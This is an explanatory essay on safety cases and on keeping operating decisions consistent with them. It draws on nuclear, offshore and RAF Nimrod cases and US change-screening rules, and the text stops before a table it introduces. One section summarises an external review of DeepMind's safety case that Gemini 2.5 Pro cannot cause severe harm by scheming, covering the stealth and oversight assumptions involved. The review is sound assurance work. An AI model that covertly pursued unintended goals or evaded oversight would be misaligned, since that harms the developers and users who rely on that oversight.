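# Keeping operating decisions consistent with a submitted safety case

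## Safety cases, operating decisions and what it means for them to agree

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways write them, as do armed forces for their aircraft. The operator normally completes the first full version before the system starts running, and a regulator or another reviewer examines it. Operation can then last for decades, during which managers and engineers make thousands of further decisions, such as fitting a different model of valve, rewriting a procedure, restarting after a fault or continuing with one pump out of service. The reasons for each decision may or may not rest on the safety case.

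The vocabulary differs between industries. US reactor operators submit a "safety analysis report", while the contractors who run nuclear weapons sites and other facilities for the US Department of Energy (DOE) submit a "documented safety analysis". Here, *submitted analysis* means the latest version of any such document that the regulator accepted or the operator published. An *operating justification* is the recorded reasoning for a later decision to start, change, continue or resume an operation. The two agree when the submitted analysis covers the actual operation, and when the reasons for the decision are compatible with the analysis's premises.

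### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, for example less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. The argument breaks each objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence, such as test results, calculations and expert judgement, supports the lowest-level claims. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. A reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe, and the operator has to show otherwise.

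*Safety cases*, the June 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives an example. An operator might claim that the reactor fuel stays intact, and so keeps radioactive material in, during normal running and foreseeable faults. The operator then needs to explain why the fuel survives each of those faults and support that argument with calculations, experiments and operating records.

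The scope of a safety case is the part that matters most for later decisions. ONR expects the operator to write down any time limits, assumptions and other conditions on which the case depends. Buhl and colleagues also propose listing which later changes the case covers and which need a new case. The *analysed limits* are the range of conditions within which the submitted analysis holds.

ONR wants operators to use the safety case to set the operating limits, the inspection and maintenance schedule, the operating instructions, the training requirements and the emergency plans. These apply the safety case's argument to the daily running of the plant. Many of them exist to protect a *credited control*, which is a safeguard that the submitted analysis relies on, such as a leak detector or an operator's response to an alarm.

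Under a prescriptive rulebook, by contrast, the regulator specifies the equipment or the test, and the operator shows that it complied. Buhl and colleagues point out that rules are usually public and clear-cut, that regulators can enforce them consistently, and that compliance is often easy to demonstrate. But rules also go out of date, and they give a company little incentive to do more than they require. A safety case makes the operator, which tends to know its own system best, responsible for working out what is safe. A reviewer then has to exercise judgement, and an inadequate case will sometimes pass. Critics have argued for years that safety cases give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, though most practitioners think they work.

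This difference affects every later decision. Checking a change against a safety case means asking whether the argument still holds, rather than whether the change breaks a rule. A plant can stay within all its operating limits even after a premise behind them has become false.

### Where the practice came from

In the United States, the practice developed around the safety analysis report that a reactor operator submits to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to obtain its licence. The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000) dates the rule on later changes to 1962. Under that rule, an operator may change the plant as described in the report without prior approval if the change meets certain conditions. The report therefore stayed in use after licensing as the standard against which each change was compared.

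*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. They came to the offshore oil industry much later, in response to the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea production platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, reproduced in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The government made those regulations in November 1992, and they took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the evaluation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. HSE's guide to the 2005 version of the regulations summarises Cullen as recommending that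 HSE should also have to accept each case.

AI developers publish two documents that resemble parts of a safety case. A *safety framework* sets rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and a *system card* or model report gives a model's test results and the reasons for its release. Buhl and colleagues argue that proving a framework was followed is not enough for a safety case, because the developer must also justify the framework itself and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. Feakins and colleagues find a gap in the research on AI safety cases because it concentrates on the moment of deployment, whereas older industries build and maintain the safety argument from early design to decommissioning.

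### Planned changes and discovered conditions

Kelly and McDermid point out in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that the first version of a safety case relies largely on predictions of how the system and its operators will behave, because nobody has observed them yet. They conclude that the safety case will almost inevitably need revision, even if the design and the regulations never change.

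One is a planned change. Somebody proposes to alter the equipment or a procedure, or to run a test that the analysis does not describe, and the operator checks beforehand whether the analysis would still cover the operation. This check, called *change screening*, is difficult when a change looks irrelevant. DOE's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) gives the example of a drinking-water pipe that workers reroute above the control centre for safety-related motors. The pipe has no safety function and may not appear in the analysis, but its new position creates a new way for the motors to fail. Repairs can also turn into changes. If maintenance staff have to plug some tubes in a heat exchanger, and the analysis makes no allowance for reduced capacity, they are no longer restoring the plant to its design.

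The other is a *discovered condition*, a fact learned during operation that may contradict the submitted analysis. DOE lists three sources. Staff may find that the plant differs from its description, such as when the analysis lists three pumps but the building has only two. An incident may expose a weakness, or new information may emerge, such as an error in an old calculation. The contractor has to start the process when it finds a *potential* inadequacy, even if it hasn't yet confirmed a real one.

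A planned change and a discovery differ in the effect of doing nothing. An operator who is unsure about a planned change can leave the plant alone and remain within the analysis. After a discovery, the plant is already in the doubtful state and may have been for years, so leaving it alone is a decision to continue in that state. DOE therefore requires the contractor to put or keep the facility in a safe condition while it evaluates the problem. DOE suggests evaluating the two-pump building with the change-screening questions that the contractor would have asked if someone had proposed removing a pump.

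Some departures are not proposed in advance and can go unnoticed. Kelly and McDermid describe the warning buzzer in the cabs of British trains. The safety argument depends, perhaps without anyone having written it down, on drivers noticing the buzzer and acting on it. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex and drive on. Nobody proposed that change, and inspecting the train would not reveal it because every part would be in order. It becomes a discovered condition only when someone looks at what drivers do. *Drift*, in which operating decisions gradually depart from the submitted analysis without anyone deciding to revise it, can begin this way.

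### Three ways a decision can disagree with the analysis

**The operation lies outside the analysed limits.** Unit 2 of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut draws its cooling water from the sea, and in 2012 its analysis covered water up to 75 °F. That August the sea became too warm. The operator obtained an emergency licence amendment that let it average its temperature readings, and its engineers looked for spare margin elsewhere, but this was not enough. *Millstone Unit 2 UHS* (Ambrosini, 2012), an email to colleagues at the NRC, reported on 12 August that the unit had exceeded its limit and had begun the shutdown that its licence required. Had the operator kept the reactor running, anyone could have seen the disagreement by comparing the measured water temperature with the limit in the analysis.

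**The plant or procedure no longer matches its description.** At THORP, a plant at Sellafield in north-west England that reprocessed spent nuclear fuel, a pipe broke and dissolved fuel ran into a sealed cell. By the time the operator learned of the leak on 20 April 2005, it had lasted at least eight months and 83,000 litres had escaped, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. The safety case relied on staff detecting such a leak and recovering the liquid within a few days, as Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)* recounts. But the operator had not kept the leak detection equipment in working order, and staff had not followed key operating instructions. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* adds that the operator had modified the plant's operations around 1997 without properly considering the effect on the pipework.

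**The reasons for the decision contradict a premise of the analysis.** Suppose an emergency pump at a reactor has deteriorated, and an engineer argues for leaving it in service because the accident that would require it is extremely unlikely. NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a manual for inspectors, rules out this argument even if the estimate is correct. Calling a pump operable means that it can do its job when the accident happens, so the determination must assume that the accident occurs. The engineer's argument drops that assumption and doesn't show whether the pump would work.

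The same thing happened at THORP. The plant's accounting data, which tracked the levels in its tanks, indicated that something was wrong. HSE, as quoted by Bellona, found that staff did not appear to consider a leak a credible explanation until the evidence was incontrovertible. Modern Power Systems reported that the operator's own board of inquiry described a "new plant" culture in which nobody expected THORP to leak. But the safety case depended on staff looking for leaks and finding them within days. The detection it promised was unlikely while staff explained away the readings in the belief that the plant did not leak.

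The US change rule makes a distinction similar to the one between the first two of these disagreements. Its definition of tests that an analysis does not describe separates use of equipment "outside the reference bounds of the design bases" from use "inconsistent with the analyses or descriptions". Operators can detect the first with a measurement, such as water temperature, and the second by checking the plant against a drawing, for example by counting pumps. Contradictory reasons are harder to catch, because every reading may be within limits and every component may be where the drawing shows it. DOE describes ordinary screening as comparing the proposed change with the text, figures and tables of the analysis, and that comparison does not cover why someone wants to go ahead.

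A reviewer can see the contradiction only if both the reason for the decision and the safety case premise it contradicts are in writing, and either may be missing. US reactor operators must keep a written evaluation of each change they make under the change rule without seeking approval, but carrying on as before is not a change and so needs no such evaluation. NRC warns its inspectors that the operator may or may not have formally documented the basis for an everyday judgement that a fault does not affect a safety function, and that they should ask. Premises are often no better recorded. Kelly and McDermid found that many safety cases leave assumptions implicit and treat context as something everybody knows. Besides, a reason like "this accident is very unlikely" usually comes from a competent person and is often true, so colleagues have little cause to test it against a document they may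 not have open.

### Why disagreement is not the same as danger

When a decision disagrees with the submitted analysis, the operator loses a reason to believe the operation is safe, although it may still be safe. Twenty months after the Millstone shutdown, the unit received permission to use cooling water at up to 80 °F. CT Mirror noted that the water had peaked at 77 °F in 2012. The Day's *Millstone 2 may now use warmer cooling water* reported that this was the first such increase for any of the 13 US nuclear plants on marine waters. Running the reactor with 77 °F cooling water in August 2012 would have meant operating without an accepted analysis, even though regulators later approved that temperature. Shutting down was still the right decision given what anyone could show at the time.

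Equipment can also fall short of its description without causing harm. For example, the building with two pumps may need only two. NRC allows an operator to keep treating a component as operable when its chance of failure has risen, as long as there is still high confidence that it will do its job. DOE tells readers not to take the evaluation of a possible inadequacy as a judgement that the contractor did something wrong, though failure to evaluate one properly can count against the contractor. That seems sensible, because staff who expect blame for every discrepancy will report fewer.

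The opposite case, in which an operation agrees fully with a bad analysis, is worse. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan with 14 service personnel aboard, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review of 2009, whose findings ONR reproduces for its own inspectors, set out the faults common to poor safety cases like the Nimrod's. They are written to show that an aircraft is safe, when they should examine what might make it unsafe. They describe old aircraft as designed and ignore the effects of age. Operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original Nimrod safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer BAE Systems, gave full access to it.

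Even careful checking of decisions against a document of that quality gives little protection, because the error is in the document. ONR therefore asks its inspectors to judge the analysis as well as the operator's use of it. The symptoms of trouble it lists include a "good news culture", in which authors underplay difficulties or argue them away, and shortfalls that the operator could readily fix but defers to a forward plan with uncertain dates.

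## Recording what the submitted analysis relies on

Before anyone can check a decision against the submitted analysis, someone has to work out what the analysis relies on. The document is usually long, and the relevant sentence may be in a chapter about something else, or in a letter the operator sent to its regulator years later. Operators can keep a list of assumptions, with one entry for each condition that must stay true for the safety argument to hold. Each entry gives the condition, the person responsible for it, the procedures that depend on it and the events that would make it false.

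### Extracting the conditions

The list needs to cover the analysed limits, the credited controls, the assumptions about what people will do and the calculation methods. NRC (1996) did a small version of this when its staff compared refuelling at every operating US reactor with what each operator had told the regulator. For each plant, they looked for the temperature limit of the spent fuel pool, the cooling equipment assumed to be running in the calculations, and the assumed delay between shutting down the reactor and moving the fuel. They also noted words such as "normal" and "emergency", which might imply how often the operator could do something. They had to search the safety analysis report, the technical specifications (the operating limits attached to the licence), the documents supporting later licence amendments and other correspondence.

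Each limit then needs to be compared with the limits operators actually use. NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996) describes a mismatch at the Maine Yankee reactor. To calculate the highest pressure an accident could cause inside the containment building, engineers had assumed a starting pressure of 2.0 pounds per square inch above atmospheric, but the technical specifications allowed 3.0. A starting pressure of 3.0 gave a calculated peak above the building's design pressure. The control room staff could therefore obey every operating limit while the plant was in a condition the analysis didn't cover.

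Maine Yankee also shows why calculation methods belong on the list. In 1989 the NRC set conditions on the operator's use of a computer code for analysing a loss of cooling water from the reactor, and the operator did not satisfy them. The validity of the reported results depended on meeting those conditions, but someone reading only the results would not have known the conditions existed.

Assumptions about people are the hardest to extract because authors often leave them out. The argument for the warning buzzer in British trains depended on drivers still paying attention to it, and the THORP safety case depended on staff finding a leak within days. For each credited control, the person compiling the list can ask who has to notice something, what they have to do about it and how quickly.

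An entry should also give the reason for the condition. NRC surveyed six utilities and one reactor supplier about their design records, and in 1991 it recommended keeping the information in a central place with an emphasis on the "why" of the design. An engineer who knows only that the limit is 150 hours can tell whether a plan breaks it, but needs to know what the wait is for to judge whether some other change makes 150 hours too short.

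### A filled-in entry

The 150-hour figure comes from Millstone Unit 1, an older neighbour of the reactor that had to shut down in 2012 when the sea became too warm. Spent fuel produces less heat as time passes after a reactor stops, so the longer the operator waits before moving it into the storage pool, the less heat the pool's cooling system has to remove. NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) sets out the waiting times in the plant's safety analysis report and the cooling equipment that went with them. The first four rows below follow NRC's account, and the others illustrate what the operator could have added.

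| Part of the entry | Millstone Unit 1, moving fuel to the storage pool |
|---|---|
| Claim that depends on it | Cooling keeps the pool below its design limit of 150 °F during refuelling |
| Condition | Fuel movement starts at least 150 hours after shutdown for part of the core, or 250 hours for the full core |
| Credited controls | The pool's own heat exchangers for part of the core; these and the reactor's shutdown cooling system together for the full core |
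| Source | Safety analysis report, section 9; the operator used the same times in a 1988 licence application |
| Owner | The manager who approves the refuelling schedule |
| Dependent procedures | The refuelling procedure, with a stop before the first fuel movement; a procedure for connecting the two cooling systems |
| What would make it invalid | A plan to start sooner; more stored fuel than the calculation allowed for; warmer or slower cooling water; shutdown cooling out of service |
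| Next review | Before each refuelling, and whenever the operator changes the pool or its cooling |

The owner here is the person who would first hear of a plan to start early. An engineer at head office may understand the heat calculation better, but might learn about the schedule only after the fuel had moved. The owner does not need to be able to redo the calculation, as long as they know when to ask someone who can. An operator can also attach a measurement to the entry, such as the hours between shutdown and the first fuel movement, to warn that the condition is in doubt.

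It is easy to copy a result from the analysis into a procedure and leave out a condition the result depends on. By early 1994 Millstone's operator knew about the problem with its waiting times, so it had a contractor calculate new ones for the next refuelling and wrote them into the procedure. The contractor had assumed a cooling water flow of 1,250 gallons per minute, but NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) records that the procedure did not include an instruction to control the flow to that rate.

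A design feature can be lost the same way. The design for the operator's 1978 and 1988 modifications to the storage pool included half-inch holes in a return pipe to stop it from siphoning water out of the pool. Nobody put the holes in the work instructions, and the operator ran the cooling system without them until its own staff noticed in August 1995.

### How Millstone's refuelling departed from its report

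In ten refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991, the operator of Millstone Unit 1 began moving the full core before the 250 hours had passed. In seven of them, it waited less than 150 hours. It never carried out the written evaluation that the change rule required.

The pool never exceeded its temperature limit. But in most of these outages the fuel gave off more heat than the pool's own heat exchangers were designed to remove, so the operator also used the shutdown cooling system. From 1980 to 1991 it did so without a written procedure. The analysis had credited the two systems together, but only for fuel that had cooled for 250 hours, and nobody had calculated whether they could cool hotter fuel. NRC concluded that there had been no actual safety consequences, though the pool could have exceeded its limit.

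The operator had a good opportunity to notice the mismatch in 1988, when it applied to store more fuel in the pool. Its staff calculated the heat load using the 150-hour and 250-hour waits. According to the NRC, nobody who prepared or reviewed the application asked whether those waits matched the plant's practice. These people already had the right numbers, so a list of assumptions would not have helped them unless it had prompted someone to look up the dates of past refuellings.

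The question came up inside the company in June 1992. In October 1993 the company told NRC that the pool's cooling might have been inadequate, but it described a hypothetical case in which fuel movement began at 150 hours and did not mention the outages in which fuel movement had started sooner. In August 1995 George Galatis and the citizens' group We the People petitioned NRC, alleging that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years. Taylor (1996), in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*, adds that NRC approved full-core refuelling as a normal practice in November 1995, after assessing the equipment, procedures and heat calculations. As with the warmer seawater at Unit 2, NRC could accept the practice once someone had analysed it.

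NRC eventually treated separately two issues that the petition had combined. It found that moving the full core at every refuelling was not a violation, even though the report called this the "abnormal" or "emergency" case, because the agency could not show that these words committed the operator to doing it rarely. Moving fuel too early was a violation, because the report gave the waiting time in hours, which left no room for argument about what the operator had promised. Anyone listing what an analysis relies on should therefore check whether a word like "abnormal" is meant as a limit and, if so, replace it with a number.

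### The demand to all US reactor operators

The refuelling survey that followed found similar problems at plants other than Millstone. NRC reported that 15 units at nine sites had needed to change their practices or their licensing documents to make the two agree. At many plants the procedures were only loosely tied to the assumptions, and operators of 23 units at 12 sites had to upgrade their procedures to implement the assumptions directly. The assumption these procedures typically omitted was the waiting time before moving fuel.

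NRC had known about the wider problem for years. Inspections in the 1980s had found operators modifying plants without understanding the plants' design bases, which are the functions each piece of equipment must perform and the values that bound its design. In 1992 the agency recommended that operators assess their records. It then drafted a letter asking them to describe their programmes voluntarily, but all but one commenter thought the letter unnecessary, and NRC dropped it in 1993.

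On 9 October 1996 the NRC stopped relying on volunteers and announced that it was requiring information from all commercial nuclear plants (NRC, 1996). Operators had 120 days to reply in writing, under oath or affirmation. Each had to describe how it controlled changes to the design and how it found and corrected problems. It also had to explain why it had concluded that procedures reflected the design bases and that the equipment's actual arrangement and performance matched them, and to judge how well its programmes worked overall. The NRC estimated that a reply would take 400 hours on average, or about ten weeks of one person's time. That is enough to describe a record-keeping system but hardly enough to check a whole plant against its records.

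In December 1997 the agency proposed fining Millstone's operator $2.1 million, which NRC (1997) described as the largest civil penalty it had ever proposed. The fine covered failures at all three units: $500,000 for inadequate engineering, $1 million for not correcting known problems, $500,000 for breaches of the technical specifications and $100,000 for failures in quality assurance. The operator had often found the discrepancies itself, and at a meeting with NRC it acknowledged that it had focused on justifying deficiencies rather than correcting them. Accounts of Millstone can give the impression that the fine was for early refuelling, but NRC dealt with that separately in 1999 and imposed no further fine, partly because most of the violations were too old and Unit 1 had closed for good. All three units had meanwhile stood idle for about two years, which must have cost the company far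 more than $2.1 million.

### Keeping the list current

A list of assumptions goes out of date in the same way as the report behind it. The refuelling survey found that the safety analysis reports for 18 units at ten sites lacked the latest information on cooling the pool, although it existed elsewhere in the files. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, explains that US operators had to update their reports periodically, but that neither they nor NRC had made sure every new analysis went in. This mattered for later decisions because the change rule applied only to what the report described. If an operator added equipment to meet a new safety requirement and left it out of the report, somebody could later alter that equipment without any change screening. Thompson's paper was part of the review that Millstone had prompted, which led to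 the revised rule in NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999).

NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) requires an operator to send the agency, at least every 24 months, a summary of the changes it made without prior approval. But changes made since the last update already count as part of the safety analysis report, so an engineer has to check a proposal against those changes as well as the last published version. The operator therefore has to update the list on the day it accepts a modification, and use the fixed cycle to catch whatever people forgot.

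Small changes also need to be assessed together. NRC's 1991 survey recommended tracking minor modifications to show that together they did not undermine existing calculations. Ten pieces of equipment that each draw a little more power may overload a backup battery, even if none would alone.

The regulator also restricted deletions. According to Thompson, the staff's position at the time was that an operator could not remove material from its safety analysis report unless the plant or its procedures had changed. Otherwise, an operator whose practice contradicted a statement in the report could resolve the inconsistency by deleting the statement.

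Entries in the list need to be searchable by location and by the function they protect, as well as by equipment name. NRC warned in 2001 that a word search of the report can miss indirect effects, such as a change to one system that alters the temperature around another. A search for "drinking water" would not have found the motors beneath DOE's rerouted pipe. Entries also need to be quick to find when a component is faulty, because the plant may be running while somebody looks for the answer. For this reason, NRC's 1992 policy allowed operators less time to retrieve information for judging whether a faulty component still works than for designing a modification.

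### Nimrod and the paperwork objection

All this assumes the analysis is worth following. Millstone's operator ignored usable numbers, but the Royal Air Force's safety case for its Nimrod aircraft would not have protected XV230 however closely anyone followed it.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the loss of Nimrod XV230 to fuel leaking onto a hot pipe in the lower fuselage, in a bay that had no automatic fire suppression. The danger arose from the aircraft's design and modifications from the 1960s onwards. BAE Systems produced the safety case between 2001 and 2005 at a cost of more than £400,000, according to the passage of *The Nimrod Review* (2009) quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of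 RAF Nimrod Xv230*, found that the company had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among those that nobody had properly dealt with. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Officials accepted the work as complete during a slide presentation.

Haddon-Cave concluded that safety cases in the armed forces had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety, and had even become dangerous because they reassured people. He found that Lord Cullen had heard much the same complaint during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson advises reviewers to try to show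 that the system is unsafe, to counter the tendency of those who write a safety case to look for evidence in their own favour. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) adopted this advice for their own work in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. On this view, keeping decisions consistent with a document written to reassure people achieves little.

The objection is correct about documents like the Nimrod's, but comparing a document with the real system is one of the better ways to discover that the document is bad. At Haddam Neck, another Connecticut reactor, NRC inspectors compared the design records with the plant and found errors in the calculations for the emergency generators, the backup batteries and other safety systems. The operator resolved some findings by correcting the analysis and others by changing the plant or its procedures.

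An honest entry for the Nimrod's fire hazard would similarly have had no fire suppression system to list under credited controls, and the 40% of hazards still open would have appeared as unfinished entries. Somebody who already believed that the aircraft was safe could have filled the gap with a reassuring phrase. A mechanic at RAF Kinloss who had seen fuel leaks would have been less likely to accept it, but the mechanics had no part in writing the case.

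Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them. He wanted the Ministry to bring the work in-house, give front-line operators and maintainers a major role, and make the documents short and easy to understand. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start from what could go wrong. He based these recommendations on a detailed investigation of one accident and on the experience of witnesses in other industries. He did not compare aircraft fleets with good and bad safety cases, so how much the recommendations reduce accidents remains unknown. Still, they directly address the failures he found, and someone who has to use a list every week has more reason to keep it accurate than a contractor who delivers it once.

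### An outside review of an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied this kind of hostile reading to a safety case for an AI model. In 2025, Google DeepMind had published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an understanding of its own situation to cause such harm, and its tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

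Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four months of work for one person in total. They first read it separately and wrote down their doubts. They then checked its logic step by step using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety arguments, and wrote their own description of the system and the ways it could cause harm. Finally, they weighed the test evidence and wrote three arguments against the case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

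They found that the case did not describe the system it was about. It did not specify whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and other software that let it act. It was also unclear where people would use it. DeepMind had referred to "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If a team later gave the model access to another internal system, nobody could tell from the case whether this was a change.

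The period of validity was also vague. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to anything measurable. That is a serious omission in an argument based on what a model cannot do, because the developer is working to build the capabilities that would make the assumption false. As Barrett and colleagues point out, models are more useful when they understand their own situation, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which developers also want. The four months had long passed when the review appeared in April 2026.

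The case had no triggers for re-evaluation either. The reviewers suggest reassessing a case when the developer updates the model, tests show a jump in ability, the model gets new users or uses, or new information about threats emerges. They also want the developer to collect reports of odd behaviour and near misses, and use these to update the record of hazards.

Much of DeepMind's argument relied on the assumption that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this assumption. They cited as counterevidence the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. This example shows that severe harm can happen by accident despite ordinary oversight. It is weaker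 evidence about deliberate sabotage, which was DeepMind's subject, though a model that can make a single damaging change may not need much stealth.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, though they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. They praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and regarded the gaps as typical of the field. If the case was research, the missing entries are work still to do, but a manager who relied on it to deploy a model would have had no stated condition under which to stop.

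## Deciding whether a planned change is still covered

An operator that has listed what its analysis relies on can check a proposed change against the list. It then has to decide whether the analysis would still cover the changed plant and whether the change needs the regulator's approval. US reactor operators make both decisions under the change rule, section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations. The criteria the NRC wrote into the rule in 1999 were still in force in 2026.

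### Screening under the US reactor rule

The NRC defines a change as adding, removing or modifying something in the plant or its procedures in a way that affects a function the design depends on, the way staff perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that it will work. Replacing a calculation in the safety analysis report is therefore a change, even if nobody touches the equipment. Rewriting a procedure is also a change if the new version gives operators less time to respond than the report assumes.

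For each proposal, the operator takes these steps:

1. Check whether a more specific regulation governs the change, as one does for emergency plans. If so, follow that regulation.
2. Check whether the technical specifications would have to change. If so, NRC must approve the proposal.
3. Screen the proposal by deciding whether it meets the definition of a change at all. If it does not, go ahead.
4. Evaluate a real change against eight criteria. If it meets any of them, apply for a licence amendment and wait.
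5. If it meets none, make the change, keep a written evaluation of why it needed no amendment, and send NRC a summary within 24 months.

Tests and experiments that the report does not describe go through the same evaluation.

In the third step, a part's function matters more than whether the report mentions the part. NRC gives the example of a pump whose bearings do not appear in the report. The operator still has to consider new bearings because they could affect the pump's performance, which the report does describe. Taking a component out of service for maintenance is not a change, but leaving it out for a long time has the same effect as removing it. Changes that the regulator prompted also need evaluation. For example, if an operator connects a new diesel generator to its safety equipment to meet an NRC requirement for coping with a total loss of power, the connection might make that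 equipment more likely to fail.

The operator must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changed procedures for five years. A proposal that does not meet the definition of a change does not require a written evaluation. It is still worth recording a sentence or two of reasons for that decision, because a mistake at this step is the hardest to find later.

### The eight criteria

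An operator needs NRC's approval if a change would do any of the following. The examples come from NRC's explanation of the 1999 revision.

| The change would | Example or boundary |
|---|---|
| 1. Make an analysed accident more than minimally more frequent | The accident moves into a more frequent class, such as from "not expected during the plant's life" to "expected" |
| 2. Make important safety equipment more than minimally more likely to fail | Stress in a pipe exceeds the engineering code's allowable value, or two backup systems lose their separation |
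| 3. Increase the radiation dose from an analysed accident more than minimally | The calculated dose from dropping spent fuel rises from 25 to 65 rem |
| 4. Increase the dose from an analysed equipment failure more than minimally | A waste tank or filter would release more if it failed |
| 5. Create the possibility of a different type of accident | A new cause of an accident already in the report does not count here, but may count under criterion 1 |
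| 6. Create the possibility of an equipment failure with a different result | The failure has effects that the existing analysis does not cover |
| 7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | The operator wants to accept more metal fatigue in the reactor's cooling pipes |
| 8. Depart from a calculation method described in the report | The operator switches to a method that NRC has not approved for that use |

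A change that meets a criterion needs approval, but it is not necessarily dangerous. Before 1999, the rule called such a change an "unreviewed safety question". NRC dropped the term because people confused the need for approval with a finding about safety. A change that meets none of the criteria must still comply with every other regulation and engineering standard that applies to the plant.

### Why small increases are allowed but new methods are not

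Under the old wording, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read strictly, this covered any increase, however small. The NRC concluded that this strict reading had burdened the industry without a clear safety benefit.

NRC based its argument for allowing minimal increases on how it had licensed the plants. Reviewers had sorted accidents into broad frequency classes, and had usually assumed that equipment would fail rather than estimating how often it would. The dose limits were also deliberately cautious. A slight increase in either frequency or dose could not have changed the decision to grant a licence, so NRC saw little reason to review it. But it wanted "minimal" to stay well below a "significant" increase, the level at which it must complete any public hearing before amending a licence.

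Operators can judge whether an increase in frequency or equipment failure is "minimal" without calculating it. If the effect is so small or uncertain that nobody could reasonably conclude that the probability had changed, the operator can treat it as no increase. That wording came from NEI 96-07, guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. Several commenters wanted numerical thresholds, but the NRC did not put any in the rule.

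The old rule had also required approval for any change that reduced a "margin of safety", a term it did not define. Criteria 7 and 8 replaced that test. Under criterion 7, an operator can make a change that brings the plant closer to a barrier's design limit, or up to it, as long as the change does not exceed or alter the limit. NRC described a plant whose report listed an emergency cooling water flow of 700 gallons per minute, although its worn pumps could deliver only 500. If the operator showed, using the same calculation method, that 500 gallons still kept every barrier within its limits, it could keep the pumps and correct the report without an amendment.

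Without the condition about using the same method, an operator could gain margin just by switching to a less cautious one. Suppose the method in a report predicts a peak pressure of 48 units against a limit of 50, and a less cautious method predicts 42 for the same plant. Switching methods would give the operator six more units of margin on paper. It could then make a physical change that adds five units, even though the original method would predict 53, which is over the limit. NRC foresaw this sequence, in which an operator revises the analysis, updates the report and then finds that a later change needs no approval. Because the method is a separate criterion, the operator has to justify the new method before using it to support a physical change.

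There are two exceptions. An operator may alter part of an existing method if the results are essentially the same or "conservative", meaning closer to the limit. It may also switch to another method that NRC has approved for the intended use. An example in NEI 96-07 confused the two exceptions by accepting a revised method whose results resembled those of another approved method. NRC corrected this reading in 2019, after a review of the damaged steam generator tubes at the San Onofre plant in California showed that the guidance needed clarifying. An operator that switches methods needs an approved one, even if the results are similar.

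NRC made a related correction to criterion 5. Readers could take the guidance to mean that a new accident did not count if its effects were milder than those of some accident already in the report. That reading is reasonable for a small pipe that breaks beside a larger one, because the two events are related. It does not work for an accident unlike any in the report, because there is no analysis to compare it with.

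### How permitted changes add up

"Minimal" is defined numerically only for dose. According to NRC, a change may raise the calculated dose without approval by up to a tenth of the difference between the current figure and the regulatory limit. For an accident in which spent fuel is dropped, the limit at the plant boundary is 300 rem to the thyroid (a rem is a unit of radiation dose). If the current figure is 50 rem, the allowed increase is a tenth of the remaining 250, or 25 rem, so an operator could make a change that raised the dose to 70 rem. If the current figure is 25 rem, the allowed increase is 27.5 rem, so a change that raised the dose to 65 rem would need approval.

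The allowance applies to each change separately. The starting point moves after each one because changes already made count as part of the report. The table shows what could happen to a plant that starts at 60 rem, with 240 rem of margin, if every change uses its full allowance.

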